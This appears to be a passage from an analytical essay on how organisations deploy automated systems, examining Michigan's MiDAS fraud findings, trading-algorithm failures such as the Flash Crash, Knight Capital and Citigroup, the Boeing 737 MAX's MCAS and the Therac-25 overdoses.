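In *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court set out the claimants' account of what happened after a mismatch. MiDAS sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account, which many people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming. Claimants had to say whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. If they did not reply within ten days, or gave an answer that the software treated as incriminating, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back with interest and a penalty of four times the amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 before interest. It could take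 the money from wages and tax refunds.

This resembles the Dutch practice of stopping an allowance when a parent did not answer a letter. But Dutch officials could phone the parent, and in the 2024 study's sample they phoned someone in 96 of 600 childcare claims that the model had selected. In Michigan nobody looked at a case unless the software referred it to an investigator or the claimant appealed.

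### What the 93% error rate measures

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from the state's own review of only some of the cases the system flagged as fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 53,633 flagged cases. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state had by then reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. A Guardian report copied in the AI Incident Database adds that the computer had made the decision in all of these cases.

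The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished a much larger review eight months later and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First review, computer decided | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review, computer decided | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review, investigator also involved | 22,589 | 44% |
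| Full review, all cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The best figure for the share of the computer's own decisions that the state reversed is therefore 85%. If the full review included the first batch, as seems likely, the state reversed about three-quarters of the computer's remaining decisions, a lower share than in the first batch. The totals leave out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through an appeal.

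Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may often have identified a real overpayment but wrongly labelled it fraud. Fraud requires intent, and a difference between two wage figures is not evidence of intent. The Dutch inquiry of 2024 also criticised officials and laws for treating mistakes as fraud.

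The difference between 85% and 44% is the closest thing in either case to a measure of what a human decision-maker adds. It suggests that investigators prevented many false accusations, but the software chose which cases to refer to them, and those may have been clearer cases of fraud. Even with an investigator involved, more than two in five findings were wrong, so adding a person to the process would not have made the agency's approach to fraud safe.

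### Appeals, refunds and the courts

Claimants had a right to appeal, but the agency made it hard to use. State auditors found in April 2016 that people accused in 2014 had not received proper notice and so could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditors also wanted the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). A claimant named Patterson, whom Michigan Public (2015) interviewed, paid a lawyer $2,000 he had set aside for taxes, and a judge found no evidence against him.

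The people who did appeal gave the agency plenty of warning. The backlog of cases awaiting a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Auditors later found that judges had upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 8% is a poor estimate of how often the system was right overall. But an agency that loses so many appeals has good reason to review the cases nobody appealed.

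The agency took the decision away from the computer in August 2015, after 22 months, which was faster than the Australian government managed with Robodebt. But it left the existing findings in place and did not finish reviewing them until August 2017. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) puts the refunds at $20.8 million for about 44,000 reversed cases. Some mistakes lasted longer. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) quotes a woman from whose benefits the agency was still taking nearly $300 every two weeks after clearing her of fraud.

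Meanwhile, the accusations had brought in money. The fund that received penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. The state gained from these false accusations until somebody forced it to give the money back, though this doesn't prove that anyone wanted false accusations.

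The court cases moved slowly. The agency settled one federal lawsuit in early 2017 by agreeing to keep the reforms it had already made (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). Another group of claimants sued for damages in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state argued for years that they could not, until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people could seek money from the state for a violation of their constitutional right to due process. Three months later, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million, more than seven years after it had stopped the automatic findings.

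### What the automation added

In the Netherlands, automation did little to increase the scale of the checks. The model selected about 330 childcare claims a month, in a scheme that about 583,000 households used, and the number depended on how many officials were free to check them. The model also made no final decisions. If the department had kept the model but dropped the all-or-nothing rule and the fraud label, a wrongly selected parent would usually have faced a delay and some paperwork. A delay of several months can hurt a poor family, but far less than a debt of €170,000.

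If the department had kept the rules and picked claims at random, it would still have ruined families, though they would less often have been poor, single or foreign. The model directed a dangerous process at the people least able to withstand it, and nobody who handled their files could see why it had picked them. It also learned from the results of that process. When an official stopped an allowance because a letter went unanswered, the model presumably received one more example of an incorrect claim, which would have made it more likely to flag similar families.

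The policy explanation is mostly right about the Dutch case, but the benefits department still did not deploy its selection tool carefully. Officials at the social affairs ministry had warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a very severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules. The department connected the new tool to that penalty the same year and used it for more than six years before properly examining its results. Testing how well the model found errors could not have revealed the danger, which lay in what happened to people after officials found an error.

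The policy explanation is much weaker in Michigan. Fourfold penalties were a political choice, and investigators got many cases wrong too. But the agency had handed the decision, including the judgement about a person's intent, to software that could only compare records. Staff time also no longer limited the number of accusations. An investigator would have had to open each old case, and might have noticed that the evidence was gone. The contractor CSG warned in May 2014 that documents for claims transferred from the old computer system were often no longer available, but MiDAS could issue a finding without them.

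## Does risking its own money make a firm careful? Trading algorithms

A firm that trades shares by computer bears much of the cost of its own mistakes, whereas in Michigan the claimants wrongly accused of fraud by the state's software paid for the error. The firm also usually learns the size of its loss within hours. The who-pays view therefore predicts that the firm will limit its own losses tightly and take less care over harm to the wider market. Regulators' detailed published accounts of several trading failures help to test this prediction and to show whether firms keep the controls they adopt afterwards.

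### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1,000 points in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next fifteen minutes. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on this Flash Crash that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the report.

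Prices had already been falling that day because of fears about European government debt. Buyers were becoming scarce, even for the E-Mini, a heavily traded futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares. Standing orders to buy it had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 pm.

At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company, which others later identified as Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 E-Minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Its algorithm aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, and took no account of price or time. The company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using a combination of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts of that earlier sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes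 on 6 May.

Volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm sells 9% of that number, or 1,800, in the next. High-frequency traders, who use computers to trade very rapidly and avoid building up large holdings, buy these contracts and resell them to one another several times. Volume rises to 60,000, so the algorithm now sells 5,400 a minute, although no more buyers want to keep the contracts.

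The joint report describes the same kind of feedback. Between 2:41 and 2:44 pm, high-frequency traders traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their own holdings by only about 2,000, and the price fell about 3%. In the 15 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded another 27,000, almost half of all volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then standing orders to buy had shrunk to $58 million, and the price fell a further 1.7% in those 15 seconds.

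At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover, even though the fund company's algorithm went on selling until about 2:51.

Meanwhile, a second crisis had begun in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop if prices moved too far. This made sense for each firm, because its staff could then check whether the prices were real before risking more money. But so many firms withdrew at once that there were no genuine buyers for some sell orders, which went through at the extreme placeholder prices that firms post when they do not want to trade. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, according to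 *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, many of them for small investors, because the prices were at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Trades below that threshold stood, so anyone who had sold at half price had to accept the loss.

The firms that withdrew had good automatic protection for their own money, but no firm was responsible for what would happen if they all used it at once. That fits the who-pays view. The fund company's choice of algorithm seems to fit it too. Selling faster into a falling market is expensive for the seller, but a mutual fund invests other people's money, so its investors would presumably have borne most of that cost.

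### Arguments over the cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, immediately defended the fund company's order. It pointed out that the order made up less than 5% of sales in the worst three and a half minutes, and that more than half of it was sold while prices were rising. Both figures are compatible with the joint report, but the order's share of all sales is misleading when high-frequency traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, investors who wanted to reduce their holdings sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those who wanted to increase them bought about 50,000. The algorithm sold about 35,000 in that time, more than the difference between the two.

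In 2015 the US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded from London. His program placed very large orders to sell E-Minis and kept changing or cancelling them so that they would not go through. This practice, known as spoofing, is meant to make other traders expect heavy selling. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program's orders made up 20–29% of all E-Minis on offer on 6 May, until he cancelled them at 2:40 pm New York time. Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers, and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in a related criminal case.

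Some months before Sarao's plea, Aldrich and colleagues wrote that he was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They examined the complete millisecond-by-millisecond record of orders and found that sell orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relationship to later price movements. His admission is good evidence of what he did, but weaker evidence of how much his orders affected the market.

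They thought the joint report's explanation fitted the data but were less sure why the fall ended. Trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 were being published with longer and longer delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and prices started to recover just afterwards. The labelling began shortly after the five-second pause, so the pause may not have been enough by itself to end the fall. *The Flash Crash* by Menkveld and Yueshen, another paper with the same main title, argues instead that traders who normally keep prices in line across markets had stopped doing so, which left the large seller dependent on buyers in one market.

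Whichever of these accounts is right, the fund company let software sell $4.1 billion of contracts with no minimum price. CME Group called the way the company entered the orders legitimate and "consistent with market practices", which suggests that other firms might have done the same.

### Circuit breakers, price bands and the Market Access Rule

In 1988, after a crash the previous October, US exchanges adopted circuit breakers that stop all share trading when the whole market falls too far. The fall on 6 May was not large enough to trigger them. Five weeks later, the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes.

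A pause of this kind begins only after the price has moved. In May 2012 the SEC therefore approved price bands, which prevent trades in a share outside a set range, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains. The range is based on the share's average price over the previous five minutes, according to Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ*. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the original width as 5% either side of that average for shares in the main indexes and 10% for most others, with wider bands at the start and end of the day. If a share had averaged $40, a 5% band would allow trades only between $38 and $42.

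That November, the SEC (2010) adopted the Market Access Rule, which dealt with the firms that send the orders. Some brokers had been letting customers use their electronic access to an exchange without checking the customers' orders. The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared this to lending a car to a friend without a licence and letting him drive alone. The rule requires brokers to run automatic checks on customers' orders and their own before they reach the market, and to block any that look mistaken or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also review their controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify every year that they comply.

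None of these controls depends on how the software chose the order. A price band would block a one-cent sale whether the program had learned to trade from data or followed fixed rules. It would not stop a program from losing money steadily at normal prices.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It had been subject to the Market Access Rule for more than a year when its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends the parts to exchanges, went out of control on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how this happened:

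1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function in the router called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. Power Peg relied on a running count of the shares it had already bought or sold, which told it when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program. Nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg.
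4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed.
5. On 1 August, orders carrying the marker reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without a working count, it went on sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders.

The server had received 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, the router sent out millions of orders, which led to more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

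Knight had a chance to prevent this. Starting at about 8:01 am, before the market opened at 9:30 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The firm also had no procedure for acting on the errors its software detected.

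Knight had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians looked for the problem while the router was still trading. They made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

None of Knight's controls stopped the orders. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to the router, and its final positions were more than 3,000 times that size. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened, raised no alarm, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened but could not quickly identify its source. A cap on prices did not apply to the 212 orders because customers had sent them before the market opened.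 Knight also had no control that compared the orders entering the router with the orders leaving it.

The firm knew how to build a better safeguard. One of its trading groups had software that automatically shut down certain strategies when they exceeded their profit and loss limits. Other groups had written procedures for installing new code, but the router's group had none.

In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. But Knight itself took a very large loss. The SEC (2013) later fined it $12 million, less than 3% of that loss, in the first case under the Market Access Rule.

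### What Knight's managers believed

Knight's case is hard to explain on the who-pays view, because the firm saved almost nothing by not having a second technician check the eight servers and would itself bear most of any loss. If the check had cost $1,000, it would have been worth paying for even if it reduced the chance of a $460 million loss by only 1 in 460,000.

Supporters of the view can reply that Knight badly underestimated the danger, and the SEC found good evidence for this. Before the Market Access Rule took effect, Knight's staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied. They did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive, who signed the annual certificate in March 2012, and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements all believed that the controls complied with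 the rule. The certificate was defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, but the SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake.

Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover data from a weekend test to quote prices in the real market, losing the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a check of the test data to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC concluded that Knight had tried to prevent only "the exact problem at hand" from happening again.

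The incentives view explains part of the case. The SEC approved the exchange's new programme on 3 July 2012, which left Knight about four weeks to finish the code if it wanted its customers to take part from the first day. But the SEC did not blame haste for the failure, and Knight had made the untested change to Power Peg seven years earlier.

If Knight's mistake was mainly a failure to imagine what could go wrong, risking its own money was a weaker protection than it seems. The prospect of a loss gives a firm a strong reason to guard against the failures it expects, but cannot make it guard against a failure that nobody there has thought of.

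### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, a mistake at Citigroup's London trading business showed both better controls and some familiar weaknesses. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

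The trader usually checked the total in one field on the screen. That field depended on outside price data that were unavailable that morning, so the software used a price of minus 1 and displayed minus 58 million. This was close enough to the expected figure for the trader to continue. A window then opened with 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss the window without reading the rest. A second window showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

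Automatic controls stopped most of the sale. The table's figures come from *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty notice from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

| Stage | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| Order created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Blocked before trading began | $255 billion |
| Sent to a trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by controls while the algorithm was running | $163 billion |
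| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm also sold slowly, because it was designed to spread the sale over the whole day. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. By then an index of European shares had fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

That was about a tenth of Knight's loss, although the original mistake was far larger. The controls clearly reduced the loss, but nobody whose job was to monitor the trading caught the error in time. The team responsible was on leave, and the person covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A separate risk team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

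A simple limit on the total value of an order would have rejected the whole basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, but in nine years nobody had added it to the London desk. The limit would have protected Citigroup's own money as well as the market, so it is hard to explain why only New York had it by looking at who would bear the loss.

The bank had also had a failure in May 2021 that closely resembled Knight's. In both cases, a change to one part of the program disabled a safeguard elsewhere, and nobody found out until real orders arrived. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, Citigroup staff switched off a check in January 2021 that seemed to duplicate another one. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control against duplicate orders. When a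 client sent in an order four months later, the system turned it into 1,066,493 orders, at about 600 a second. The exchange discovered the problem, because Citigroup's own monitors relied on alerts from the disabled control.

Citigroup had plenty of other warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority had criticised its controls repeatedly since 2018, and so had the bank's own auditors. In November 2020 the auditors judged that only 61% of the controls they tested on the trader's desk were effective. Traders in another part of the business had changed one limit about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval. The regulator accepted that Citigroup was repairing faults throughout this period and had fixed most of those its auditors found, with the rest due to be fixed by the end of 2025. But it concluded that the bank had not acted quickly enough.

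The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority's part of the fine was its first penalty under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the authority. So few penalties could mean that most firms have good controls, or that regulators seldom examine those controls closely until there is a public failure.

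### The market halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breakers have a better record. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* notes that before 2020 they had stopped trading only once, in October 1997. Under the version that exchanges adopted in 2012, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. In March 2020, as fear of Covid-19 spread, the market fell by 7% on four days, and trading stopped as planned each time. On 16 March, it stopped one second after the market opened.

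The exchanges reviewed these halts with several large investment and trading firms in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They concluded that the system had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed trading without causing harm. The exchanges were judging their own system, but the WFE, a trade body for exchanges, also found that selling pressure eased after the halts. It found no sign that traders had rushed to sell beforehand for fear of being unable to sell later.

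Critics question whether the halts were useful when the bad news was real. The economist Chen, whose work MIT Sloan describes, modelled a market with and without a circuit breaker and found that having one generally lowers share prices. Despite the halts, the S&P 500 finished between 5% and 12% down on each of the four days. The halts were a good test of whether an old safeguard still worked, but not of whether it could contain faulty software, because the pandemic explains most of the selling.

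The circuit breakers had been dormant for longer than Power Peg, but people had kept testing them. The organisations that distribute US share prices test the halts four times a year, and every exchange must join at least two of the tests. While preparing for a 2019 test, the exchanges discovered they had different plans for reopening after a 20% fall, and agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. The SEC had also asked for a review of the whole system before the pandemic began.

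This is evidence that the financial industry can learn lessons and retain them, but it comes from a single, simple rule that every firm in the market can see. A large bank has many limits, most of them visible only to its own staff. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order in a share whose price had moved by more than 5%. In March 2020, while the exchanges were studying how their halts had performed, Citigroup's staff raised that threshold to 15% because markets were so volatile. Nobody reviewed it again until after the mistaken sale in May 2022.

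## Does safety regulation keep automation in check? Aircraft and medicine

Aircraft makers and the makers of many medical devices need official approval before they can sell a new model, whereas regulators usually fine a bank only after its trading software has gone wrong. Crashes are also public, and victims can sue. If organisations are careful anywhere, they should be careful here, so failures in these sectors are stronger evidence against the view that organisations deploy automation carefully than failures in a welfare agency are.

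The airlines' overall record supports that view. In 2024 Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra estimated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 2018 and 2022 had a 1 in 13.7 million chance of being killed. Between 1968 and 1977 the chance was 1 in 350,000, about 39 times as high. Computers took over much of the flying in those fifty years, so automation has at least been compatible with a much lower risk of death. The recent figure includes the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed everyone on board and involved software that most pilots had never heard of.

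### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was selling a new, more fuel-efficient version of its A320. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report, using about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the airlines and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

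The 737 sits close to the ground, and the new engines fitted only if Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled. When the nose was already high, engine thrust pushed it higher still, which could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre the control column also went slack in the pilot's hands, where FAA rules required a smooth resistance. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which worked as follows:

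1. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
3. If the pilots used their electric switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds. If the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

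The third step made sense if the angle really was too high. But MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, switching between them from flight to flight, so one broken sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

At first MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, and only in high-speed conditions that are rare on passenger flights. In March 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original.

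Boeing had already built a safer version of the system for a military tanker, the KC-46, and returned to much the same design after the crashes.

| Version of MCAS | Sensors | Repeated movements | Could pilots overcome it by pulling back on the column? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KC-46 tanker | At least two | No, one per activation | Yes |
| 737 MAX as sold in 2017 | One at a time | Yes | No, they had to cut power to the stabiliser motor |
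| 737 MAX after the redesign | Two, which must agree | No, one per event | Yes |

The airliner lacked protections that the same company had built into the tanker it supplied to an air force, so it is hard to argue that nobody knew how to limit such software.

### What Boeing knew and whom it told

In 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing considered this reaction unusually slow, since a typical pilot took about four seconds. The company recorded the result in six updates to an internal document, but never told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots about it, because no rule specifically required it to.

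Engineers also asked the right questions. In December 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. The following June, a colleague answered a similar question by wrongly writing that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty. That month, a test pilot had trouble because MCAS kept reversing his corrections. Another engineer replied that this was not a safety matter, except that a pilot could end up fighting the system until the aircraft was badly out of balance. The project's chief engineer, who approved the design, later told investigators he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

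Commercial pressure affected what Boeing disclosed. Airlines wanted pilots of the older 737 to fly the MAX after only a short computer course, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact", and they agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official agreed without knowing about the change. Investigators could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

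Boeing replied to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had never hidden MCAS, and that its employees had repeatedly described it to regulators as new. That is partly true, since FAA staff saw the expanded version during flight tests, but separate groups each received only part of the information. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that the FAA would probably have demanded a special review if its technical staff had understood the whole system.

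The FAA also relied on Boeing to check much of Boeing's own work. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. One of these employees had approved the plan to call MCAS an addition to speed trim. Delegation is an old practice, and airlines became much safer under it, but it works only if the manufacturer's staff pass on bad news. When FAA specialists objected, their managers could overrule them. At least 18 FAA officials, most of them technical experts, advised that the MAX's rudder cables were too exposed to damage from a broken engine, and the agency certified the aircraft anyway.

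### Two crashes in less than five months

On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave a false reading, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported some of the warnings he saw but not the switches he used. The next day the fault recurred with another crew on the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

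Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises their conclusion that Boeing set off the chain of events but that the accident needed the other failures too. The findings, as given in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, also include a wrongly calibrated sensor, the incomplete log and weaknesses in the crew's flying that had shown up in earlier training. These faults were real, but airlines everywhere employ some average pilots and make some maintenance mistakes, and a safe design has to allow for both. Dobbe takes from Leveson the lesson that operator error is a product of the operator's environment. In this case, that environment included a manual that did not mention the system the pilots were fighting.

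Within nine days of the crash, the FAA sent airlines an emergency instruction that reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser but did not mention MCAS. In December its staff estimated that, without new software, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 more fatal crashes over 30 years, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA expected the new software by July 2019 and let the MAX keep flying in the meantime.

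House investigators called this gambling with the public's safety, but FAA staff may have thought the risk was small because the agency's figures imply one crash for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft (4,800 × 30 ÷ 15). About 350 aircraft flying for seven months would total roughly 200 such years, giving a 2% chance of a crash before July.

The calculation's weak point was its assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. By then, false readings had set off MCAS on two known flights. One had crashed, and the other had a third pilot to help. If half of all crews failed, the same calculation would give about one crash before July. Two flights are a tiny sample, but they were the only real cases available and a reason to distrust the one-in-100 figure.

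On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two MAX crashes to 346. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, with the FAA last, on 13 March. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAXs since the first crash.

Boeing and the FAA each later reviewed how MCAS was approved, and neither found a violation of the rules. If they were right, the rules were partly at fault, because they let a manufacturer get approval without telling the regulator what the company's own test pilot had found.

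### What it cost Boeing

The MAX did not carry passengers again until December 2020, after Boeing had rewritten the software and the FAA had required simulator training for pilots. In January 2020, before many of the cancellations, Boeing estimated the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion.

The criminal case against Boeing was much less severe. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines, and improved its compliance. Two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. The families' lawyer, writing in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), argues that this exposed Boeing's failure to keep its side of the agreement. Prosecutors also decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. In 2024 the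 company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms.

The Justice Department then dropped the prosecution in return for $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. The deal lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025). Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse, although he thought the agreement failed to secure "the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected the families' challenge on 31 March. It refused to rehear the case in May, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Prosecutors charged only one person, Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Civil claims have continued, and Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports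 one verdict from August 2026.

Boeing paid heavily for its mistake, so the who-pays view explains the MAX poorly unless we apply it to individual managers, none of whom a court has convicted. The incentives view does better, because Boeing cut corners when Airbus had a new model, even though strict regulation and the threat of lawsuits remained in place. Boeing also badly underestimated the danger, as Knight Capital did. But the regulator that had missed the danger could ground every MAX in the country in a day and keep them grounded until Boeing fixed the design. Nobody had comparable power over Robodebt. The power to stop a product probably explains more of the airlines' good record than makers' care before launch does.

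### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

A similar failure happened in medicine thirty years earlier. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and at least three died from their injuries. Leveson, the safety engineer, reconstructed the accidents with Clark Turner in 1993.

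The machine treated patients either by spreading a weak beam of electrons over the skin or by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target, which turned the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The main danger was that the strong beam would fire with no target in place.

AECL's earlier machine, the Therac-20, had separate electrical circuits and mechanical interlocks that physically prevented this. For the Therac-25, the company left out many of them and relied on software to check the equipment's position. It reused some code from the older machines, which had seemed reliable. The Therac-20 contained one of the same programming errors, but its hardware stopped the beam and blew a fuse, so the error hurt nobody and went unrecognised.

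At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The software missed any correction made during the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets, so the machine combined settings from both modes. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54" and an indication that the patient had received too little radiation, so the operator pressed the key to continue. Investigators estimated that the patient had received at least 16,500 rads, compared with an ordinary dose of about 200.

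AECL had assessed the machine's safety in 1983, but left programming errors out of the analysis on the grounds that testing had reduced them. That may explain why it found the first reports so hard to believe:

- June 1985, Georgia: a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could have delivered an unspread beam, and AECL replied that it could not.
- July 1985, Ontario: AECL could not reproduce the fault but blamed a switch. It replaced the part and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer.
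- December 1985, Washington state: AECL told the hospital that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the patient's burns, and that it knew of no similar cases.
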